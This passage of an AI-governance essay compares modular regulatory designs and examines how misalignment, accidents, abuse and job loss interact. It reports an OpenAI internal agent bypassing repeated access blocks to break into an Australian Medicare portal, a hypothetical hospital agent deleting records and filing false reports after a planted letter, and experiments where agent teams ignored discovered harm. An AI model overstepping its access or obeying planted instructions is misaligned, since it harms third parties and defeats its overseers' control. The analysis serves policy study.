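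Separate tracks can also overlap, as they do in Google DeepMind's version. It treats a model that can greatly accelerate AI research as both a misuse risk, because someone might steal it, and a misalignment risk, because the model might act without direction. Better security against theft would not stop the model from misbehaving inside the company. Neither framework has a track for AI's effects on jobs.

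### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. This modular form let xAI sign only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of the code.

The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

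- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They send the EU's AI Office one report with the results for each model and the safeguards they have chosen. This common procedure is therefore the core of the framework, and the named risks are its modules.

Under the code, the deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm, so nobody has to decide whether an attacker, a careless user or the model itself was to blame before reporting. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to people's health. A national core could copy this rule and avoid many arguments about which module should receive a report. The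 duty falls on the model's developer, though, so a hospital that noticed a problem would not have to report it under the code.

### Framework treaties and their protocols

States have made modular treaties for decades. A framework treaty sets general aims and a procedure for member states to meet, and later protocols add specific duties that each state can accept or refuse.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began with three protocols, on mines, incendiary weapons and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A state must accept at least two protocols to join. In 1995 the members added a protocol on blinding lasers before armies had made much use of them, so members can add a module without waiting for a disaster. But they work by consensus, and their long talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a protocol.

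Europe's air pollution treaty is a better guide to governing risks that interact. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution contained few firm duties. Its first protocol, in 1984, funded a shared pollution-monitoring network, which was in effect the framework's core. Later protocols covered sulphur in 1985, nitrogen oxides in 1988 and volatile organic compounds in 1991. But nitrogen oxides and organic compounds react to form ozone, and both sulphur and nitrogen make rain acidic, so the right limit for one pollutant depended on the others. In 1999 the members agreed a protocol that set national limits for four pollutants together.

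They could do this partly because they had spent 15 years measuring the same things in the same way. For AI, this suggests that states could begin with common incident reports and tests, add a protocol wherever they agree, and merge protocols when evidence shows that two risks are connected. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is formally a framework convention and could grow this way. Agreeing on frontier models would be the slow part. Europe's governments took 20 years to get from the first treaty to the combined protocol.

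### When one remedy affects another risk

The example of the two agencies that took turns setting their instruments gives an exact condition for when modules can work separately. As before, y₁ and y₂ are reductions in misuse and accidents. Each module controls one instrument, x₁ or x₂, and each instrument also has a side effect on the other module's risk:

y₁ = x₁ − ax₂

y₂ = bx₁ + x₂

Here a is how much the accident module's instrument worsens misuse, and b is how much the misuse module's instrument reduces accidents. If each instrument is adjusted in turn to meet its own module's target, each full round multiplies the error (the distance from the solution) by ab and reverses its direction. In the earlier example a was 2 and b was 1, so each round doubled the error. If both were 0.5, each round would leave a quarter of it. Adjusting the two modules separately therefore works as long as ab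 is less than 1. If either side effect is zero, the process settles almost at once.

So legislators should draw the boundaries between modules where the side effects are weak, and put strongly connected instruments under one authority. They will not know the side effects in advance, but common incident data would help them find out. With that data, the people running the core could check whether misuse rose after the accident module's rules changed.

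Layers do not help much with interactions between requirements. A system can correctly earn a security certificate through one chain of standards and tests and a reliability certificate through another, without anyone having checked whether the security measures make errors harder to notice. Layers do make some changes easier. Engineers can replace a testing tool in layer 4 without an act of parliament, provided the new tool still measures what the standard requires. Changing the law at the top is slower, since the standards, tests and certificates below may all need revision.

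A modular framework needs two things that none of the designs above fully supplies. It needs a default owner for any harm that fits no module, with the power to act at once and hand the case over later. Otherwise the core might collect a report that nobody has to respond to. It also needs someone who can overrule a module. OpenAI's leadership can do this inside the company, and the SEC can overrule FINRA, but nobody had that power over the ozone and climate treaties in the HFC case.

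Whoever holds these powers will be much like the head of a single agency, but would settle only conflicts between modules and cases that no module covers. The ordinary rules would stay in the modules.

### The hospital case with a core and modules

Suppose the hospital is in a country with such a framework, and that its accident module lets hospitals choose an agent's permissions for themselves. The framework would then handle the case like this:

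| Step | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | The frontier developer registers its model, and the software company registers the records agent | The core links the two entries |
| 2. Dismissals | The hospital tells the labour module that it is dismissing the clerks | The labour module pays them wage insurance |
| 3. Incident | A doctor notices missing records, and the hospital files one incident report | The core makes the accident module the lead and copies in the others |
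| 4. Emergency | The accident module reviews the agent's permissions | It suspends the agent's power to delete, and the hospital restores its backups |
| 5. Attack | The abuse module finds the planted letter and reports it to the police | It warns other hospitals about similar letters |
| 6. False report | The testing laboratory reruns the agent on copied files, with and without the letter | If the false reports recur without the letter, the misalignment module orders the developer to investigate |
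| 7. Restart | The accident module writes a final report | It requires a person to check deletions before the hospital switches the agent back on |

Step 6 makes good use of the core, because a single hospital could not run that test and the register would show where else the model was in use. Still, 3 false reports in 200 reruns might not be enough to tell whether the cause was misalignment or accident. The developer would have to investigate either way, so the order can be issued before the cause is known.

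Steps 5 and 6 could also produce a conflict. The misalignment module would call for sending the planted letter to outside researchers, who could use it to test other models, but the abuse module would call for keeping it secret, because other attackers could copy it. An official with the power to overrule both might send the letter to a few approved laboratories first and publish it once developers had fixed the weakness.

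The dismissals and the false report are still the hardest events to connect. The labour module would receive notice of the dismissals in step 2, but the accident module might reach step 7 without any question about staffing. It would help to add a question to the incident form about who was supposed to catch the error and whether the hospital had cut that job. The accident module could then require a human check, and the hospital could decide whether to bring back the clerks or give the work to someone else.

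## Can the four kinds of risk be kept apart in practice?

Part of the disagreement is about the risk categories themselves. Separate instruments work best if officials can tell which risk an event belongs to, and a modular framework needs its risks to be only loosely connected. If misalignment, abuse, accidents and labour effects keep overlapping, there is a stronger case for a single authority, or at least for a strong shared core.

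### What the word "accident" leaves out

In a short post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) attacks the usual categories of existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, when the developers may have ignored an obvious danger, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Neither word describes that behaviour, which he expects by default wherever an unregulated technology can seriously harm outsiders.

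Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety, replied that calling something an "accident" often does imply blame when a company has put a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural", the word Krueger prefers, sounds more as if nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook developers' incentives to be less careful.

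Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep the distinction between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that does something they never wanted. Newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI refer to bad people using it, so they need a name for cases where the AI does something its designers never wanted. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, two countries at war might each have an AI system that follows orders, and the systems might kill everyone in the crossfire.

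Shah seems right about the word "accident", since investigators can call a crash an accident and still hold the manufacturer responsible. Defining accidents to include careless deployment, as many people do, addresses the complaint about negligence but not the one about incentives, because a regulator who asks only who made the mistake will leave in place the pressure that led to it.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke, 2022), a post Sam Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, an accident or a case of misuse can also have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Krueger's estimate that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural would then have no clear meaning. One could still ask how much incentives contributed to a particular risk, which is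 a more useful question for a regulator.

A comment on Clarke's post borrows a finer scale of blame from law:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the harm was a known side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew the harm might happen.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

This scale grades people's conduct, so a court could use it for any of the four risks. It is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide in advance which tests to require.

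### A shared cause

Two risks can interact because the same pressure increases both. Before Uber's fatal crash in 2018, engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because of competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects, so the engineers were also thinking about their own careers. More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that regulation and liability also have to change the pressures engineers face.

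The crash is good evidence that competition can contribute to an accident, but showing that competition also increases another kind of risk requires a second case. Clarke suggests that researchers who want publications and a good reputation may release models, or the methods for training them, that other people then use for mass misinformation. This is plausible, but Clarke offers it as a concern and does not document a case.

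Pressure inside an organisation could be another shared cause. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind three past technological disasters. It argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those same processes. If so, one weak safety culture could lead to several kinds of harm. But a study that looks only at disasters cannot show how many organisations had the same habits and avoided disaster.

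### One risk opening the way to another

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, sets out the main steps from the company's incident report:

1. In June, an engineer who was looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered version of a common software installer. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
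2. In September, a fake recruiter contacted a second engineer, who later downloaded a coding test with hidden malware onto a company computer.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control over two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token that gave permission to deploy software.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program, and then used Binance's own signing service to move the money.

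The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's partners helped to freeze close to $3 billion within a day.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The rest of the theft relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and "none of it required a model," Segal said. Segal thinks few security experts have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies already use, although they have spent years studying hackers' use of AI models.

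Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job. This incentive to stay silent helps the attacker. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports.

The theft shows that a company's AI tools can give an attacker a route through its network. It is weaker evidence that careless use of AI made the theft possible. If the tool had more access than it needed, the case resembles the hospital's records agent, where an accident risk made an attack worse. If the attackers used the tool with just the permissions of the engineer whose computer they controlled, they might have done the same with ordinary software. The deployment token, which had nothing to do with AI, may well have been the more serious weakness.

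### A remedy with side effects

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and modify the model. Supporters see this as a remedy for concentrated power. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued while at Meta that control over distribution takes power away from individuals and benefits a select few.

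Publication also ends the developer's control over access. Kilian points out that the developer cannot retract a dangerous version or push a security update to every copy. Hostile states and criminal groups get the model when everyone else does. Kilian also cites research that found basic additional training can remove a model's safeguards.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce this danger by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement that the new model would otherwise have made.

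Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so it can no longer withdraw the model, and other people could try to train the missing skills back in. Removing those skills presumably also makes the model less helpful to security teams looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The scores measure skill rather than use, so they cannot show how much misuse the removal prevented or how much the publication will cause. They do show that a developer can sincerely try to limit a side effect and still release a model far better at hacking than the last one.

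Kilian treats openness as a spectrum. A government could therefore restrict only the most dangerous models and leave the rest open, but it would need to weigh the risks of abuse and concentrated power together to decide which models to restrict.

### An event that fits several categories

In June 2026, OpenAI had one of its internal agents research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

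The AI Incident Database records that the agent bypassed repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information.

The breach fits at least two of the four risks and looks like a third:

- It resembles misalignment because the agent used means that nobody had asked for. But its goal, research on medical spending, was the one it had been given, so a strict definition based on wrong aims might exclude it.
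- It resembles an accident because OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards reach other people's systems.
- To the staff of Services Australia, it would have looked like abuse, since someone or something had broken into their server. But no person intended an attack.

Several bodies had some claim to act. The reasons in the table follow from these bodies' general roles, and its dates come from Information Age and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reports in the Guardian.

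| Body | Reason to act | When it learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It ran the agent | By 12 August |
| Services Australia | It owns the portal | 11 September, a day after OpenAI's email arrived |
| Australian Signals Directorate | It defends government systems | 15 September |
| National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | They coordinate the response to cyber incidents | Nine days after the email |
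| Australia's AI Safety Institute | It studies dangerous AI behaviour | Nine days after the email |
| Prime minister's office | It oversees the whole response | Nine days after the email |

OpenAI notified Australia 83 days after the breach. It discovered the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs, then took another 29 days to write to Australia. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. By 24 September, the breach was public and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had criticised the company's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

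A single regulator would not have prevented these delays, because it could not have acted before OpenAI told someone. But how the problem was categorised did matter once the email arrived. OpenAI described it as a "security vulnerability" and emailed a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day. The message then went through the cybersecurity staff of Services Australia, who reasonably set about confirming the flaw in the server. The AI Safety Institute, which had the most reason to ask why an agent had broken in at all, heard more than a week later.

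A shared incident form, like the one in the modular design, would have helped here without requiring Australia to merge those bodies.

### Agents that leave safety to one another

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental evidence on how harm can arise between parts that each seem safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, they tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, comparing single AI agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model, to see whether good behaviour in one agent carries over to a team.

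In the first task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

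Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a project manager dividing it among eight coders, who could not talk to one another. They ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. The pattern partly reversed on a second task, where the agents had to build a news recommender and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot use tests of one agent, or even of a team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

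Srinivasan and colleagues think the main reason is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Coders in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so discover that it missed sick patients. When they did find a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each coder was sensibly following its instructions by staying within its own module.

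To check this explanation, the researchers measured how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had found harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. The figures are for the sepsis task, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team (points) | Advantage that remains (points) | Share explained |
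|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what the system had to achieve. Unlike the safety lead, the document seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

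A third set of tests used ten consulting projects, some of them ethically dubious, such as a request to help evade sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than single agents did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than either. With most of the other models, ordinary teams and single agents differed less.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign teams to test their programs, so another difference could account for part of the link. They also used an AI model to label the agents' behaviour and told it each run's final result beforehand. The model had to support its labels with quotations, but knowing the result may still have influenced them. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

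These results make it harder to separate misalignment from accidents. No agent was an attacker, none had goals that conflicted with the team's, and each might have passed a safety test on its own. Srinivasan and colleagues call the result a failure of alignment, but an investigator could equally call it an accident caused by poor organisation.

The experiment did not test whether the same lesson applies to regulators, with agencies in place of coders and a lead agency in place of the safety lead. Agencies may behave differently because they have legal duties, budgets and critics, and can remember what went wrong last time. At most, the results suggest that agencies should not rely on meetings and mutual review alone, and that someone with authority should examine the whole system.

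### Arguments about the whole system

Kilian offers a broader theory of why risks interact, which divides structural risks into three groups. In the first, existing conditions such as competition lead to dangerous AI. In the second, AI changes the conditions, for example by making weapons easier to design. The third group consists of feedback loops, in which each change strengthens the next. Trust, power and incentives drive all three, at every level from individuals to states.

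An arms race shows how a loop might work. One state distrusts another and puts untested AI into its defence systems. The other state does the same, which confirms the first state's fears and makes a serious accident more likely. Kilian also describes how US limits on chip technology led to a black market in advanced chips and sped up the development of China's own chip industry.

The chip example describes something that happened, although Kilian does not estimate how much of China's progress the limits caused. Most of the other links rest on argument, and some of the historical claims, such as the role of social media algorithms in the Brexit referendum, remain disputed. A diagram shows which factors increase or reduce others, but it cannot show which links are strong without measurements. Kilian seems aware of this and proposes simulations and scenario exercises to study the links.

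The theory is most useful as a list of places to look for side effects. It is less useful to a legislator deciding which rules to put under one authority, because that decision depends on how large the side effects are, as the earlier example of two agencies showed. If nearly everything affects everything else, the theory could justify almost any boundary.

Paz (2025) claims in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that rules based on risk categories tend to displace harm instead of eliminating it. Such rules put heavier duties on systems classed as high-risk, and Paz expects companies to respond by moving the danger to areas the rules don't cover.

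In Paz's main example, a regulator requires bias audits for AI that makes important decisions, such as hiring. A company splits its hiring system into a filter, a recommender and a human review, each of which falls below the legal threshold. Any audits cover the parts separately, but the discrimination comes from how they work together. Small companies that cannot afford such arrangements leave the market.

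For example, suppose auditors accept any stage at which women's success rate is at least 80% of men's. If it is 85% of men's at each of three stages, every stage passes, but women get through all three at only about 61% of the rate for men (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61).

Paz describes something companies could do but documents no case of a company doing it. Paz calls the example illustrative and not tied to any jurisdiction, yet also says the pattern is "repeatedly observed". Paz also doesn't estimate how much harm moves elsewhere. The amount matters because a rule that prevents 100 unfair decisions still reduces the total by 70 if 30 reappear elsewhere.

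Industry's switch to HFCs, which protected the ozone layer but warmed the climate, better supports Paz's argument because it is a real case in which an environmental rule moved harm into another field. The sepsis experiment supports a different step in the argument, because coders who each looked after one module often failed to check the finished program. Neither shows that AI companies have split up their systems to avoid regulation. Researchers could test that by comparing the results of whole hiring processes before and after a law takes effect.

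### The evidence for each pair of risks

Four risks make six pairs, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Pair | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and accidents | The team experiments and the Medicare breach | How often this happens outside tests |
| Accidents and abuse | The Binance theft | Whether the AI tool had access it did not need |
| Misalignment and abuse | The Medicare breach, which looked like an attack | A case in which one led to the other |
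| Labour effects and accidents | The hospital case, which is hypothetical | A real case |
| Labour effects and abuse | None | A real case |
| Labour effects and misalignment | None | A real case |

The evidence of overlap is strongest for misalignment and accidents, partly because people disagree about where to draw the line between them. For accidents and abuse, Binance is a serious case, but what it shows is unclear. The Uber crash and Kimi K3.1 Pro are harder to place in the table because they link an accident and abuse to competition and concentrated power, structural pressures that don't belong to any of the table's pairs.

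This evidence is enough to reject a system in which each regulator sees only its own reports, but it doesn't show that one agency should hold all the tools. Showing that would require a rough estimate of how large the interactions are, and only the team experiments measured one, under conditions the researchers designed to create a conflict.

As for labour effects, the Binance attackers exploited an engineer's search for a new job, but nothing suggests that AI prompted the search. The lack of cases may partly reflect what investigators ask, since an inquiry into a breach normally examines the server and the software and may never find out who used to check the work.

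## Does job loss belong in the same framework as safety?

Labour effects are the hardest of the four risks to fit into a framework built for safety. Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI product and then hires four trainees instead of the usual ten. Nobody misuses the product, it makes no mistakes, and it pursues the aims the firm gave it, so a safety regulator who tested it would find nothing to fix.

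It is also hard to say who caused the loss. The developer sold a general-purpose tool, and the firm was trying to keep up with rivals that used tools from other developers. If the firm had bought no AI tools, it might have lost clients to those rivals and hired fewer trainees anyway. Finance and labour ministries control the usual remedies for lost work, but they have no say in how companies train or test models.

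### Employment and pay since ChatGPT

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and found no widespread job loss. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the group where a model could help with the most work.

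Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay changed little. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

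Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher borrowing costs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

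In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could see which Danish employers had actually adopted chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the fall.

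That counts against the simple story that employers are replacing trainees with chatbots. But it does not rule out job losses at firms whose rivals adopted AI, and the data end before most of today's AI agents existed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that adopted AI, again mostly through slower hiring.

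*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026), which uses records covering every private-sector employee in Norway, found that employment grew almost equally in the occupations most and least exposed to AI between October 2022 and February 2026, by 0.1% and 0.3% respectively. Young software developers lost ground, but young workers across the most exposed occupations did not clearly do so. The paper also cites a Swedish study that found a 5.5% fall in employment among the most exposed young workers by early 2025, and Finnish research that found no effect.

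A study can find that generative AI has had no effect on employment without ruling out job losses. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report that employed Americans spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. Suppose the workers in an occupation do 10% of their work with AI and save 36% of that time, roughly the rate people report. If employers turned every saved hour into a job cut, employment would fall by about 3.6%. When Meng and Chen redid a comparison from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, the data were compatible with a fall of up to about 3.9%, so they did not rule out even this extreme case. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, and Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing the results. They also note that young workers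 suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI.

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) reports that US layoffs employers attributed to AI rose from 4,247 in 2023 to 54,836 in 2025. But employers choose which reason to announce, and AI may sound better to investors than weak sales.

Labour's falling share of US income needs similarly careful interpretation. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported that the year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The decline started well before chatbots. Kandasamy cites a fall of 4.2 percentage points over roughly the quarter-century to 2024. The share can also fall while pay rises. If pay goes from $51 to $53 while total income goes from $100 to $107, labour's share drops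 from 51% to 49.5%. Anything that raises profits faster than pay lowers the share, so we can't tell from the 2026 figure how much of the fall is due to AI.

### What the usual remedies can do

Notice laws make employers warn staff before a large layoff. US federal law, for example, requires most employers with 100 or more staff to give 60 days' notice. This gives workers time to look for another job, but it doesn't prevent the layoff. These laws also don't apply when a firm stops hiring, which is the main reason employment has fallen among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI.

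If a clerk loses a $50,000 job and takes one that pays $38,000, wage insurance that covers half the gap pays $6,000 a year, usually for a limited time. This gives the clerk a reason to accept a new job quickly. It pays nothing to people who find no job or to graduates who have no old wage to insure.

Retraining could help both, provided the new skill stays useful. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, warns that firms can reorganise work much faster than people can retrain. In the Danish records, the earnings of chatbot users who moved to new occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But few people made such moves, and those who did may have been the most likely to prosper anyway.

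A tax on automation makes machines more expensive relative to workers, so some employers keep staff they would otherwise have cut. The tax can also fund the other remedies, but the two purposes conflict because a tax that stopped all automation would raise no money. Tax officials would also have to define automation, which is hard when the same software replaces workers at one task and helps them with another.

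Shared ownership gives the public a stake in AI companies, perhaps through a national fund that pays everyone a dividend. People would receive the dividend regardless of whether AI or something else had reduced their income. The payments may be disappointingly small, though. A fund that paid out $100 billion a year to 250 million adults would give each of them $400.

| Remedy | Dismissed worker | Graduate whom nobody hires | Worker who keeps the job but loses hours |
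|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to search | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Wage insurance | Part of the lost pay, after finding a new job | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Retraining | New skills | New skills, if the scheme admits people without a work history | New skills, if there is time to attend |
| Automation tax | Might have prevented the dismissal | Might create a vacancy | Might preserve the hours |
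| Shared ownership | A dividend | A dividend | A dividend |

### The case for joining them

The pace of deployment affects both safety and job loss. A company that rushes an AI system into use gives its engineers less time to find faults and its workers less time to find other jobs. A staged release, like the capped test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, would slow both harms, though it may only delay job losses.

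Dismissed staff can also no longer check the system that replaced them, as in the hypothetical hospital case. But the Danish survey offers some evidence that adopting AI can also create checkers. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, including reviewing AI output for quality and compliance. The fall in junior hiring may be the bigger worry, because trainee accountants who aren't hired in 2026 will not be there in 2036 to notice errors in an AI system's accounts.

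The most ambitious argument, made in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), is that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour. Employers need staff, who might strike, and governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI does this work instead, employers and governments have less reason to care what people want, and people can influence them only by voting and spending. That influence weakens too, since people without wages have less to spend and AI companies can use their profits to lobby.

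Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments are funded by sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits might likewise have less reason to listen if the public demanded stricter safety rules. Workers whom AI could replace would also have little leverage over an employer that neglected safety.

The comparison with oil has limits. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. The payroll data are another reason for caution, since they show that the first step in the argument, economy-wide displacement, had not happened by mid-2026.

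Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the remedies in the table would not solve the problem they describe. They warn that people who live on government payments may be comfortable, but that the government can gain leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

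Even if job loss and safety are connected, they don't need a single regulator. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats job loss as a possible route to gradual loss of control, in which people can no longer afford basic needs. But it places much of the response downstream, in how society adopts AI and supports people's incomes, which is mostly the work of ordinary social policy.

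### The case for keeping them apart

Covering job loss and safety in the same framework could delay both. Legislators who agree that developers should test dangerous models may disagree about who should pay for displaced workers. If one bill both requires testing and taxes automation, opponents of the tax have a reason to block the testing requirement. Supporters of wage insurance have to wait while experts argue about thresholds for biological weapons risk. Something like this has already happened with the Great American AI Act, whose preemption clause turned Bullock against the bill as written.

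A combined framework could also make regulators harder to hold accountable. Suppose a model fails a security test, but its developer promises 50,000 new jobs. An agency responsible for both safety and employment could approve the release and defend it as a balanced decision, and it would be hard to show that the agency had failed. A safety agency with no duty to promote jobs could not use them to justify the release. The combined agency might also hold back a safe product because it threatens many jobs, using safety as a pretext.

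Young people's employment fell in Denmark, but the employers that adopted AI did not drive the fall. If AI did cause it, a duty that applied only to those employers would have missed much of the harm.

A safety body that leaves out jobs could lose the public's trust, as the Council on Foreign Relations warned about Hassabis's plan. But a government can deal with jobs without giving them to the safety regulator. A labour or finance ministry can run wage insurance, retraining and dividends alone, since they have little effect on safety. The ministry and the regulator do need to coordinate on automation taxes and limits on the speed of deployment, because these change how much companies use AI and how they use it.

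### A welfare threshold

Kandasamy wants AI law to include a measurable limit on economic damage. He first compares 32 governance instruments, from the EU AI Act to companies' safety policies, on points such as legal force, risk categories, human oversight, enforcement and coverage of job displacement. None sets a measurable, enforceable limit on the total harm to employment or incomes. The AI Act classes AI used in hiring as high-risk, but this protects applicants from unfair decisions and does not limit how many jobs disappear.

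The count of 32 is less impressive than it sounds because the list includes an open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments, a method for training models, and a US executive order that the government rescinded in January 2025. It leaves out unemployment insurance, labour law and most tax law, which normally provide protection against job loss. Kandasamy is probably right that AI rules neglect the problem, but the law as a whole may not.

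The proposed measure, the Human Utility Factor, is the product of three scores:

HUF = A × W × E

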